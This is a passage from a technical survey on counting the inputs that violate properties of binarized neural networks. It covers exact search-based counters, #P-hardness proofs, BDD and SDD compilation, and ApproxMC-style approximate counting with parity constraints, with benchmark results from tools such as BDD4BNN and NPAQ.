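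Ganak's result is weaker than it looks, because most of the formulas cover tiny regions. Of the 960 formulas, 480 concern ordinary networks, with 120 at each radius from 2 to 5. The other 480 concern networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, all at radius 2. So 600 formulas each cover a ball of only 5,051 images. Even if every formula that Ganak solved was one of these 600, it failed on at least 176 of them, and the size of the region cannot explain those failures. Yang and colleagues do not analyse them, but a likely cause is the size of the CNF encoding, since one formula can contain millions of clauses.

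Exact counters have improved since. Soos and Meel (2025) present Ganak2 in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*. With a limit of one hour per formula, it counted the solutions of 1,121 of 1,600 formulas from past competitions, compared with 1,032 for the previous best counter. *CSB* (2026) describes a counter that handles formulas about fixed-width integers and has exact and approximate modes.

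| Exact counter | Test formulas | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak | 960 robustness formulas for binarized networks | 424 |
| PBCount | The same 960 | 0 |
| PBCount | 3,500 formulas on auctions, knapsack problems and sensor placement | 1,773 |
| PBMC | The same 3,500 | 1,849 |
| Ganak2 | 1,600 competition formulas | 1,121 |
| CSB, exact mode | 661 integer formulas | 418 |

PBCount's two rows show that a good result on one family of formulas implies little about another. In the sensor problems, for example, all but one of the constraints in each formula have a threshold of 1, which makes them close to ordinary clauses, whereas a neuron's threshold is often near half the number of its inputs. We don't yet know whether the newer counters do better on networks, but developers could easily test this. Baluta, Shen and colleagues published formulas for such tests in *NPAQ Benchmarks*, though it leaves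 out their largest architecture.

### The proof that counting is #P-hard

No counter is likely to be fast on every network. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that a program can check quickly. Valiant proved in 1979 that #SAT is one of the hardest problems in this class, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all the others. Counting can be hard even when finding one satisfying assignment is trivial. Setting every variable to true satisfies any formula without negations, yet Zhang, Ge and Ma note that counting remains intractable for such formulas.

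Baluta and colleagues prove that counting for binarized networks is #P-hard by turning an arbitrary CNF formula into a network. Each clause becomes a neuron, and a last neuron computes the AND of their outputs. For a clause with m literals, the neuron has weight +1 on each variable that appears plainly and −1 on each that appears negated. The weighted sum is −m if all the literals are false and at least −m + 2 otherwise, so with a bias of m − 1 the neuron outputs +1 exactly when the clause holds. The paper gives the bias as m, but the neuron would then output +1 on every input. For n clauses, the last neuron has n inputs of weight +1 and a bias of −n, so it outputs +1 only if every clause holds.

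A clause usually omits most of the formula's variables, but a network whose weights are all +1 or −1 has no zero weight to leave out the rest. The published proof avoids this by giving every occurrence of a literal its own input, connected only to that clause's neuron. But two inputs that stand for the same variable can then take different values. The formula (p OR q) AND (¬q OR r) has four models. The network from the proof has four inputs, two of them for q, and each clause neuron accepts three of its four input pairs, so the network accepts 3 × 3 = 9 inputs. For any formula, this count would depend only on the clause lengths and not on the variables the clauses share.

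The theorem is still true, and the repair is short. Give each variable p two inputs, p and p′. If a clause contains p, its neuron gives both inputs the same weight. If it does not, one input gets +1 and the other −1, and they cancel whenever the two agree. All other contributions double, so the bias becomes 2m − 2. The neuron for p OR q, for instance, outputs +1 when

p + p′ + q + q′ + r − r′ + 2 ≥ 0

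If p and q are both false and the copies of r agree, the left side is −2. If at least one of p and q is true, it is 2 or more.

Extra neurons can force the copies to agree. Let d₁, …, dᵥ be the differences p − p′ for the v variables. One neuron can test whether d₁ + … + dᵥ ≥ 0, and a second, with all its weights reversed, whether the sum is ≤ 0. Both tests pass only if the sum is zero. Another pair of neurons can test in the same way whether the sum is zero with the sign of one dⱼ flipped. If both sums are zero, their difference, 2dⱼ, is also zero, so the two copies of that variable agree. One such pair for each variable, plus the first pair, makes 2(v + 1) neurons, and the last neuron includes them in its AND. The example then needs six inputs and ten hidden neurons, and the network accepts four of its 64 inputs, one for each model of the formula. Every neuron takes input from the whole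 previous layer, and every weight is +1 or −1.

The theorem applies to regions that may be exponentially large, such as the 2⁹⁶ images that contain a given trigger. It does not apply to a Hamming ball whose radius stays fixed as the images get bigger. For example, a ball of radius 2 on n pixels holds roughly n²/2 images, and a program can run the network on all of them in polynomial time.

### Why a fast approximation is unlikely too

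Baluta and colleagues note that even estimating the count has no fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme unless NP = RP. Such a scheme would meet the (ε, δ) guarantee for any ε and δ, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and log(1/δ). RP is the class of yes/no problems for which a polynomial-time randomized algorithm never gives a false "yes" and misses a true one at most half of the time. Most complexity theorists believe that RP is smaller than NP.

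An estimate within a factor 1 + ε of zero must be zero, while an estimate of any larger count must be positive. The scheme could therefore be used to decide, with high probability, whether a formula has a model. To rule out a false "yes", one fixes the variables one at a time, always keeping a value for which the estimate stays positive, and checks the final assignment against the formula. Deciding whether a formula has a model is NP-complete, so this would put all of NP in RP. For networks, one can start directly from Goyal and Dutta's NP-completeness result.

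#P-hardness alone would not be enough, because some #P-hard counts are easy to approximate. Consider a formula that is an OR of ANDs. Counting its models exactly is #P-hard, since the negation of any CNF formula has this form and the two counts add up to 2ⁿ for n variables. But each AND is easy to count on its own: if it fixes t of the n variables, it has 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ models. The sum of these numbers is too high only because some assignments satisfy several ANDs.

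Sampling can correct for the overlap. Each draw picks an AND with probability proportional to its number of satisfying assignments, then picks one of those assignments at random. The draw succeeds if no earlier AND in the list accepts the same assignment. The true count equals the success rate times the sum of the ANDs' individual counts. With m ANDs, the success rate is at least 1/m, so a moderate number of draws gives a good estimate. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) proves an (ε, δ) guarantee for a related problem, estimating the size of a union of sets of assignments, and applies it to models built from decision trees.

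Approximating a CNF count by estimating the count of its negation and subtracting from 2ⁿ fails when violations are rare. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, so a 1% error in the negation's count is about 10²⁸. That is too large to tell a network with no violating inputs from one with 10¹⁸ of them.

The result rules out only methods that are fast on every formula and have a small error relative to the true count. It does not rule out a counter that relies on a SAT solver, which may take exponential time in the worst case but is often fast in practice.

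## Exact counting with binary decision diagrams

A search-based counter returns one number. Getting the count for a smaller radius, or the number of inputs assigned to a particular wrong class, requires running the counter again on a new formula. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents the whole set of inputs being counted. A program can count that set, split it or intersect it with another without using the network again. Building the graph takes nearly all the computation.

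### Counting from the leaves up

Each inner node of a BDD is labeled with one Boolean variable and has two outgoing edges, one for "true" and one for "false". Following the edges that match an input's values from the root leads to a leaf, 1 or 0, which is the function's value on that input. In an ordered BDD, every path tests the variables in the same order. A reduced BDD has one leaf of each kind, no node whose two edges lead to the same node, and no two nodes with the same variable and the same children.

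Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that, for a fixed variable order, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced ordered BDD (from here on, "diagram"). Two formulas are therefore equivalent if and only if their diagrams are identical, and the diagram of a formula with no models is the 0 leaf.

The neuron x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 needs four inner nodes. In the table, a node's model count is the number of ways to set its variable and all later ones so that the path ends at the 1 leaf.

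| Node | Tests | Reached when | If true, go to | If false, go to | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | at the start | B | C | 4 |
| B | x₂ | x₁ is true | leaf 1 | D | 3 |
| C | x₂ | x₁ is false | D | leaf 0 | 1 |
| D | x₃ | exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true | leaf 1 | leaf 0 | 1 |

A program fills in the last column from the bottom up. To get a node's count, it adds the counts at the ends of the node's two edges, doubling each one for every variable that the edge skips. D has one model, x₃ = 1. B's true edge goes to the 1 leaf and skips x₃, so it contributes 2. B's false edge goes to D and contributes 1, so B's count is 3. C's count is 0 + 1 = 1, and A's is 3 + 1 = 4, so four of the eight inputs are models. The program visits each node once, so counting takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

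The four nodes form a 2-by-2 grid, and Zhang and colleagues show that every cardinality constraint has a grid-shaped diagram. For "at least k of n", the grid has k rows and n − k + 1 columns. A true literal moves the path down one row, and a false one moves it one column to the right. The path ends at 1 if it leaves the grid at the bottom, after k true literals, and at 0 if it leaves on the right, after n − k + 1 false ones. Negating a literal swaps the two edges at each of its nodes.

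With the two leaves, this makes k(n − k + 1) + 2 nodes, which is of order (n − k) · k. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs 2,552 nodes, while encoding it in plain clauses would take about 10²⁹ of them. A Hamming ball is also a cardinality constraint, so a diagram with 3,902 nodes represents all 15.7 billion images within four pixel flips of a 784-pixel image.

The grid stays small because the weights are all +1 or −1. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give a bound of order 2^(n/2) nodes for a neuron with arbitrary real weights. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, the bound falls to order n · W, where W is the sum of their absolute values. They trained single neurons on 256-pixel images to tell 0 from 1 and then rounded the weights. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with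 two. With five digits, building the diagrams ran out of memory in all ten cases. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) builds diagrams for the same kind of neuron using boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak rules into a strong one.

### How BDD4BNN builds the diagrams

The tool BDD4BNN goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. It builds the diagram of the input region over the pixel variables.
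2. For each neuron of the first layer, it builds the grid and adds a new variable for the neuron's output, which must be true exactly when the constraint holds.
3. It joins these diagrams and the region's with AND. The result is a single diagram that relates each input in the region to the layer's output pattern.
4. It makes a second diagram from this one by removing the pixel variables. To remove a variable, it takes the OR of the diagram with the variable set to true and the diagram with it set to false. What remains is the set of output patterns that some input in the region produces.
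5. It builds the next layer in the same way, with this set in place of the region. It then joins the new layer to the relation so far and removes the variables between them.
6. After the last hidden layer, it builds one diagram per class from the comparisons in the output block, joins each to the relation and removes the last hidden variables.

In the three-input network from the earlier sections, the trigger region consists of the inputs where x₃ is true. There, v₂, v₃ and v₅ are always true, while v₁ and v₄ both reduce to "x₁ or x₂". Of the 32 conceivable patterns for v₁ to v₅, only 11111 and 01101 can therefore occur. The output neuron gives class 1 for 11111 and class 0 for 01101. After the tool removes the hidden variables, the diagram for class 1 represents "x₃ and (x₁ or x₂)", which has three models, and the diagram for class 0 has the single model 001, which is the one violation in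 the truth table.

The final diagrams contain only pixel variables, so the count needs no projection. A robustness property needs only one diagram, because the number of violations is the size of the region minus the number of inputs in it that the network assigns to the correct class.

In a longer version of the work, published in 2023, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of two design choices. The first is how the tool joins the neurons of a layer. It splits them into two halves, recursively builds a diagram for each half, and combines the two diagrams. This keeps the intermediate diagrams smaller than adding one neuron at a time. For a network with 100-pixel inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, Zhang and colleagues report that this cut the time at radius 4 from 6,319 to 1,599 seconds.

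The restriction to reachable patterns matters far more. Two 100-pixel networks took about two seconds or less at radius 2 with the restriction, but neither finished within eight hours and 256 GB of memory without it. On tiny networks with no limit on the input, nearly every pattern is reachable, so the restriction only adds work.

The tool also benefits from building its diagram directly from the network instead of from a CNF formula. For a 100-pixel network with 100 hidden neurons at radius 2, the encoding of Baluta and colleagues has 717,590 variables and 1,315,602 clauses. Zhang and colleagues tried to build diagrams from such clauses in 12 cases, and none succeeded within eight hours. The direct construction took 0.79 seconds for the network above at radius 2. Converting a finished diagram into CNF does not help either. At radius 4, the conversion produced 44.6 million clauses, and the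 approximate counter could not finish on them.

### What the finished diagrams make cheap

Counting is quick once the diagrams are built. In the 2023 experiments on the 100-pixel network with layers of 100 and 50, an average run at radius 4 took 1,285 seconds, of which counting took less than five.

With a diagram for each class, one can count the violations by type. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a 784-pixel network on an image of a 1. The network classified 49,016 of the 307,721 images within two pixel flips as a 2 and the rest correctly. All of the millions of images it misclassified at radii 3 and 4 were also classified as a 2. This breakdown is useful when some errors are worse than others. For example, Zhang and colleagues say that mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable, while mistaking a tree for a car is not.

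The diagrams can also capture very rare violations. When Zhang and colleagues let the top row of 28 pixels in an image of a 7 take any values, the same network misread exactly 110 of the 268,435,456 resulting images, all as an 8.

BDD4BNN can also find the largest radius at which the violation rate stays under a threshold. It starts at some radius, 3 in the experiments. If the rate there is too high, it intersects the class diagrams with a smaller ball and counts again, without processing the network again. If the rate is acceptable, it builds diagrams only for the images exactly one flip farther out and combines them with the existing diagrams using OR. For one image of a 0 and a network with 100-pixel inputs, the largest radius was one flip when no violations were allowed and four when up to 3% of the ball could be violations. The first search took 15 seconds and the second about three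 hours.

The result depends on the starting radius because the rate can fall as the radius grows. For the image of a 1 above, the rates at radii 2, 3 and 4 are 15.9%, 21.1% and 17.6%. With a threshold of 18%, a search that starts at 3 moves down and returns 2, while one that starts at 4 finds an acceptable rate and tries larger radii. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the result only "locally" maximal.

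A program can also extract a class's essential features, which are the pixel values shared by every input in the region that the network assigns to that class. These values are a necessary condition for the class. A prime implicant explanation is a sufficient condition, a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees the class whatever the other pixels are. Shi and colleagues found an image of a 0 for which three white pixels were enough. Their network classified the image as a 0 for every setting of the other 253 pixels, even when the researchers filled those in to draw something that looks like a 1.

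### How far the method scales

With no restriction on the input, BDD4BNN can handle only small networks. A network with 36 input pixels and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons took 10,925 seconds and required 153 million nodes. With 64 input pixels and a single hidden layer of 10 neurons, the tool timed out after eight hours. Both networks classified digits poorly, with accuracies of 27% and 49%.

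Counting is much easier over Hamming balls. Zhang and colleagues tested eight networks on ten images each. All 80 cases finished at every radius up to 4, 75 finished at radius 5, and 48 finished at radius 6. The table gives the average time in seconds over the runs that finished.

| Pixels | Hidden layers | Radius 3 | Radius 4 | Radius 5 | Finished at radius 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 10 of 10 |
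| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 109 | 2,293 | 5 of 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 22.7 | 653 | 17,399 (9 finished) | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 2.0 | 45 | 1,147 | 9 of 10 |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 63.3 | 1,429 | 17,039 (6 finished) | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 50, 30, 30 | 4.9 | 101 | 1,910 | 5 of 10 |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 10 of 10 |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 403 | 9 of 10 |

Although their regions are thousands of times larger, the 784-pixel networks were among the easiest, partly because they are more robust. When a ball contains no violation, the diagram for the correct class is the diagram of the ball. In the 2023 experiments, the radius-4 runs that both tools completed on a 784-pixel network had no violations. Their diagrams averaged 3,901 nodes, compared with 3,902 from the grid formula.

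The less robust networks compress poorly. For the 100-pixel network with 100 hidden neurons, at radius 2 the tool used 5,295 nodes to represent a ball of 5,051 images, few enough to run through the network one by one. At radius 5 it used about 16 million nodes for 79 million images.

Results for regions that leave some pixels free are much like those for balls. Runs on all eight networks finished with up to 25 free pixels, or 33.6 million images. With 30, every run on the two networks with a first layer of 100 neurons ran out of memory. The trigger regions of Baluta and colleagues are far larger, with 96 free pixels.

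### Why width costs more than depth

A single AND of two diagrams takes little compute, but a layer needs many of them, and wide layers make diagrams impractical for the same reason that they make a search-based counter's cache ineffective. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, the grid has 50 nodes at the level after the first 49 pixels, one for each possible number of true literals so far. A diagram for two such neurons may need 2,500 nodes at that level, and one for three neurons 125,000. This growth is manageable in a Hamming ball because only a few settings of those pixels occur.

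The order of the variables also adds to the size of the diagrams. BDD4BNN puts a layer's input variables before its output variables. Once a path has assigned every input, its output pattern is fixed, and paths with different patterns must lead to different nodes. The diagram for the layer therefore has at least as many nodes as there are reachable output patterns. A layer of 10 neurons has at most 1,024 patterns, which helps explain why a ball of 83 million images took about three seconds for the 64-pixel network. A layer of 100 neurons could give a different pattern for every image in the ball.

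Depth does not multiply the cases in this way. A layer's input determines its output, so no layer can have more reachable output patterns than input patterns. The tool also removes the variables between layers as it goes. In the 2023 experiments on 784-pixel images, the single-threaded version took 810 seconds on average at radius 3 for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and six of the ten images ran out of time at radius 4. A network with four hidden layers of 50, twice as many neurons in total, took 11 seconds at radius 3 and 74 seconds at radius 4. The two networks differ in their trained weights as well as their shape, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

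Variable order can greatly change the size of a diagram, even for simple functions. Suppose a formula has 20 pairs of variables and requires xᵢ to equal yᵢ in each pair. If the order puts each y directly after its x, the diagram has 62 nodes. If all the x variables come first, it needs more than three million, because every combination of x values requires different y values. The order doesn't affect the size for a single neuron in a binarized network, where only the number of true literals matters, but it does for a whole layer. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general. Zhang and colleagues read the pixels row by row, from left to right, in all their experiments, so it is unclear how much a better order would help.

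### Diagrams learned by queries

Before BDD4BNN, Shih, Darwiche and Choi adapted a method for learning a function from queries so that it produces diagrams of binarized networks without building them layer by layer (*Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, 2019). The learner keeps a candidate diagram, and a SAT solver searches the region for an input on which the candidate and the network disagree. The learner uses each such input to add nodes to the diagram. When the solver proves that no such input remains, the diagram is exact on the region.

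For a final diagram with n nodes over m variables, the method needs n of these solver calls and about 6n² + n · log m evaluations of single inputs. If the whole region belongs to one class, the diagram is a single leaf, and the learner finished within two seconds in the experiments. For larger diagrams, the quadratic number of evaluations becomes a problem.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reran their tool on the network from the 2019 paper, which has 64 pixels, five hidden neurons and two classes. One of the inputs was a drawing of a smiling face, which is far from any real digit. At radius 4, the learned diagram had 6,048 nodes and took 3,481 seconds to learn, compared with 0.04 seconds for the direct construction. At radius 6, learning exceeded the time limit, while the direct construction took a quarter of a second. A learned diagram is also unreliable for inputs outside the region, so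 one must join it with the region's diagram before counting.

### Larger families of circuits

Decision diagrams belong to a wider family of representations that allow fast counting, and translating a formula into such a form is called knowledge compilation. Shi and colleagues used circuits of AND and OR gates in which only the input variables may be negated. The inputs of an AND gate must not share variables, and at most one input of an OR gate may be true at a time. A program can then count by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates, as a search-based counter does, provided that the inputs of each OR gate cover the same variables.

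Circuits that meet the two conditions are called d-DNNF. Shi and colleagues used a subclass, sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which includes all ordered BDDs and still lets a program join two circuits in polynomial time. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (Bova, 2016) shows that some functions have SDDs exponentially smaller than any of their ordered BDDs.

Shi and colleagues used SDDs to count over all 2²⁵⁶ black-and-white images of 16×16 pixels. They could handle more pixels than BDD4BNN, which failed at 64, because their networks were convolutional. Each first-layer neuron reads a 3×3 patch of the image, each second-layer neuron reads four outputs of the first layer, and a single output neuron reads the nine results. No neuron has more than nine inputs, so the diagrams avoid the many running totals that make fully connected layers hard to encode.

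The team then measured how many pixels one must flip to change a network's answer, averaged over every possible image. The algorithm starts with the set of inputs that the network accepts. It keeps those that stay in the set whichever single pixel is flipped, then repeats the test on the smaller set, counting the inputs left after each round. For "at least 2 of 3", the set has four inputs. Only 111 remains after the first round, and none remain after the second, so three inputs are one flip from a different answer and one input is two flips away.

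Two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points to distinguish the digits 1 and 2, had test accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, changing the classification took 11.77 pixel flips for the first network and 3.62 for the second. Nearly all of those images look like random noise. On real test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61, so the first network still needed more flips, but the gap was much smaller.

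### Parallel construction and recent work

BNNQuanalyst, the 2023 version of the tool, produced counts that agreed with the approximate counter's where those of BDD4BNN had not. It also spreads the work over many processor cores, running individual BDD operations in parallel and building the two halves of a layer at the same time. With 39 workers, the time for the 36-pixel network with unrestricted input fell from 10,947 to 111 seconds. The 64-pixel network still timed out, which is not surprising, since its input space is 268 million times larger.

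On Hamming balls, parallelization increased the manageable radius by about one at best. With 120 cases at each radius across 12 networks, the single-threaded version finished 108 at radius 4 and 69 at radius 5, while the parallel version finished 119 and 95. On small problems, coordinating the workers took longer than the computation itself.

Recent research on compilation looks for forms that are more compact than BDDs but keep their useful properties. *Scalable Precise Computation of Shannon Entropy* (2025) uses a diagram that has extra AND nodes for parts that share no variables and still supports counting and equivalence checks. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) works with structured d-DNNF circuits, in which a fixed tree over the variables determines how AND gates may split them. Any ordered BDD converts to such a circuit in linear time. *Proof Systems Based on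 Structured Circuits* (2026) treats ordered BDDs, SDDs and these circuits together, and *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (2026) proposes a broader class that keeps a unique form for each function.

These formats save space when a function breaks into parts that depend on different variables. A convolutional network with small filters has some of that structure, and a fully connected one has almost none.

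## Approximate counting with random parity constraints

Search-based counters and decision diagrams must account for every violating input in the region, which is impractical for wide, fully connected layers. The approximate counter ApproxMC instead counts the violating inputs in a small random part of the input space and scales the result up. It never lists more than a few dozen violating inputs at a time, however large the total is.

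The difficulty is in choosing the part. One could fix ten of 100 pixels at random values and count the violations among the remaining images. This keeps 1/1,024 of any set of images on average, but for a Hamming ball of radius 2 the count is nearly always useless. About 95% of the time, the ten values differ from the original image in more than two places, so no image in the ball survives. One time in 1,024 they all match, and 4,096 of the 5,051 images survive. ApproxMC needs to select images so that similar ones survive as independently of each other as dissimilar ones do, and parity constraints do this.

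### A constraint that keeps about half of the models

A parity constraint requires an odd or even number of chosen variables to be true. To draw one at random, ApproxMC flips a coin for each input bit to decide whether to include it, and one more coin to decide between odd and even. With 100 pixels, a constraint includes about 50.

The last coin ensures that any given assignment satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2. Two different assignments x and y satisfy it independently. The constraint treats x and y alike if it includes an even number of the positions where they differ, and oppositely if it includes an odd number. Each case has probability 1/2, because once the coins for all but one of these positions have landed, the remaining one determines whether the number is even or odd. The last coin makes the two outcomes within each case equally likely, so the four combinations (both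 satisfy the constraint, neither, only x, only y) have probability 1/4 each, even if x and y differ in a single pixel.

This independence holds for any three assignments but not for every four. If w is the bitwise XOR of x, y and z, then the parities of x, y and z determine that of w. The proof of ApproxMC's guarantee uses only pairwise independence, which is independence between any two assignments.

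### One round, and the median of several

With m parity constraints, there are 2ᵐ possible combinations of odd and even, and each combination picks out one "cell" of the input space. ApproxMC counts the models in a random cell as follows:

1. It asks a SAT solver for models one after another, up to a threshold. If the solver finds fewer and proves that no others exist, ApproxMC returns their exact number and stops.
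2. Otherwise, it draws random parity constraints over the input bits and finds the smallest number m of them that leaves fewer models than the threshold.
3. It multiplies the number of remaining models, c, by 2ᵐ. This is the estimate of one round.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with fresh constraints and returns the median of the estimates.

The threshold depends only on the tolerance ε:

threshold = 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1+ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)²

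For ε = 0.8 this is 9.84 · 1.444 · 5.0625 = 71.96. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 73, which some versions of the tool get by rounding up and adding one.

Their example formula has ten variables and 180 models. One constraint leaves about 90 models, which is still too many, and two leave about 45. A round in which two constraints leave 46 models gives the estimate 4 × 46 = 184. The run's final answer, the median of nine rounds, is also 184.

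The same procedure works for projected counting. The parity constraints use only the input bits, and after finding a model the solver excludes every other model with the same input bits. A count-preserving encoding of a network can therefore have any number of auxiliary variables without affecting the answer, though they slow the solver down.

The procedure must find m without trying every value. The original version, in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), drew new constraints for each value of m and tried the values in order. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes ApproxMC2, which keeps the earlier constraints and adds to them. The number of remaining models then never rises as m increases, so the counter can skip ahead and search backwards. As a result, the number of solver calls grows logarithmically with the number of input bits. For 100 pixels, a threshold of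 72 and nine rounds, the counter makes around 4,000 calls.

The solver also needs special support for parity constraints, because writing one on 50 variables as plain clauses without extra variables takes 2⁴⁹ clauses. ApproxMC therefore uses CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver that accepts parity constraints directly and combines them by Gaussian elimination, the method for solving systems of linear equations.

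### Why the estimate is close

Let N be the true number of models. Each model survives m constraints with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the mean number of survivors is N/2ᵐ. Because any two models survive independently, the variances of the individual models simply add up. Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, give the calculation, and the result is

variance = (N/2ᵐ) · (1 − 1/2ᵐ)

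The variance is always less than the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies at least d away from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by d².

Suppose a region contains 800 violating inputs and ε = 0.8. A round succeeds if its estimate lies between 800/1.8 ≈ 444 and 800 × 1.8 = 1,440. With a threshold of 73, a round can fail in three ways.

- It stops after one or two constraints. After two, the mean is 200 and the variance 150. Stopping requires at most 72 models, which is 128 below the mean. The probability is at most 150/128², or 0.9%.
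- It stops after three constraints with too low an estimate. The mean is 100 and the variance 87.5. The estimate is too low if at most 55 models remain, since 8 × 55 = 440. The probability is at most 87.5/45², or 4.3%.
- It reaches four constraints, where the mean is 50 and the variance 46.9, and the number of models is outside the range from 28 to 72. Any number in this range ends the round with a good estimate. The probability of a number outside it is at most 46.9/23², or 8.9%.

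The total is 14.1%. It is pessimistic, because a round that continues beyond four constraints may still succeed.

The median is wrong only if at least half of the rounds are wrong. Each round uses fresh constraints, so the rounds are independent, and the binomial formula gives a chance of about 0.4% that five or more of nine rounds are wrong. The mean would be a worse choice because one extreme estimate can shift it a lot.

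The general proof has the same structure. For ε = 0.8, its reference point is the number of constraints at which a cell has between 25 and 50 models on average. The probability of stopping at least three constraints before that point is at most 1/62.5. The probability of an underestimate is at most 1/20.68 two constraints before it and at most 1/10.84 one constraint before it. At the reference point, the probability of an error in either direction is at most 1/4.92. These bounds add up to a failure probability of at most 0.36 per round. At that rate, the median of seven rounds is wrong with probability up to 21.7% and the median of nine with probability up to 18.9%, so a run with δ = 0.2 uses nine rounds.

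The proof also explains the threshold. An estimate is accurate enough if the number of models in the cell is within a fraction ε/(1+ε) of its mean μ. By Chebyshev's inequality, this fails with probability at most (1 + 1/ε)²/μ. If μ is at least half of 9.84 · (1 + 1/ε)², that probability is at most 1/4.92 for every tolerance ε. According to *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (Lei, Takisaka and colleagues, 2025), 9.84 simplifies the proof but does not minimise the running time.

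Tan and colleagues have since checked the proof of the whole guarantee in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They found that the bound of 1/62.5 holds only for ε ≤ 1, a condition the original proof left out.

### Faster versions of the counter

Raising ApproxMC's confidence used to take many more rounds. At ε = 0.8, it needed 21 rounds for δ = 0.1 and 117 for δ = 0.001. Yang and Meel noticed that the standard analysis groups low and high estimates together, although the median is too low only if at least half of the rounds are too low, and too high only if at least half are too high. In a single round, the bound on the probability of a low estimate was 0.36, and the bound for a high estimate was 0.169.

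They fix this by raising low estimates. At ε = 0.8, a cell with fewer than about 35 models counts as 35. This makes some estimates worse but keeps them within the permitted factor, and it lowers the bound on the probability of too low an estimate to 0.157. The numbers of rounds fall to 5 and 19. On 1,890 benchmark formulas with δ = 0.001, the new version counted 1,202, compared with 998 for the old one, and was 4.68 times as fast on the formulas both could count. The average error was about 0.1, while the guarantee allows 0.8.

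Lei and colleagues then searched for the threshold and rounding value that minimise the product of the threshold and the number of rounds. Their version, FlexMC, is 1.65 to 2.46 times as fast, depending on ε. It changes only the parameters, so other counters with the same scheme could use the new values. Lei and colleagues also mention a newer ApproxMC, but it works only for ε above 1, which is too coarse for most comparisons between networks.

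Other work changes the constraints. *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020) allows shorter parity constraints by replacing pairwise independence with a weaker condition. Thornton (2026), in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, examines how much the choice of constraints matters for a given set of models. The average variance over all random choices depends only on the number of models, but on the outputs of real circuits the variance for individual choices is heavy-tailed, so a few are far worse than the rest. Thornton samples a few models first and avoids parities on which they all agree. These constraints never have a higher variance than pairwise independent ones, so the guarantee still holds, and a one-round counter misses the true count less often. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) extends the scheme of cells and medians to SMT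 formulas, which can include arithmetic as well as true/false variables.

### What NPAQ achieved in 2019

Baluta and colleagues were the first to apply this method to binarized networks with a proven error bound. Their tool, NPAQ, encodes the network and property as clauses and passes them to the third version of ApproxMC, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 by default. They trained 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and derived 1,056 formulas from them, covering robustness, planted triggers and sensitive features. They gave each formula one processor core, 4 GB of memory and 24 hours.

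NPAQ counted the models of 1,025 of the formulas (97.1%). It finished 93.2% in the first 12 hours and another 3.9% in the next 12. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 were on the largest architecture, which has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. Running time depended little on the number of models a formula had, as expected of a method that lists about the same number of models whatever the total.

The tolerance ε had a much larger effect. Baluta and colleagues varied it for three queries about how often a change in one sensitive feature raises the predicted income. The network had 66 input bits and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. The table shows the hours each query took at δ = 0.2, next to the threshold from the formula above.

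| ε | Threshold | Marital status | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 118 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 227 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1,299 | 8.79 | 3.10 | 3.23 |

When ε falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the threshold grows by a factor of 18 and the running time by a factor of about 16 on average. Baluta and colleagues write that the number of solver calls depends only on δ, but the solver must list 18 times as many models per cell. A smaller δ also increases the running time. For marital status at ε = 0.1, the time rose from 8.79 hours to 15.74 at δ = 0.1 and 22.48 at δ = 0.05, and it exceeded 24 hours at δ = 0.01.

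Estimates for the same query differed by at most about 11% across all the settings, so the coarse runs were much more accurate than their guarantee required.

To measure robustness, Baluta and colleagues trained four networks on 100-pixel images of digits and counted the adversarial inputs around 30 test images for each network. The table gives the averages.

| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | Timeouts |
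|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 561 | 26,631 | 685,415 | 16,765,457 | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 789 | 35,156 | 928,964 | 21,011,934 | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 518 | 24,015 | 638,530 | 18,096,758 | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 664 | 25,917 | 830,129 | 29,138,314 | 22 |

They conclude that the network with a single hidden layer has fewer adversarial inputs than the other three at every distance up to five flips. Their averages contradict this, because the network with layers of 100 and 50 has fewer at two, three and four flips. The single-layer network has the lowest average only at five flips.

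### Giving the solver the neurons directly

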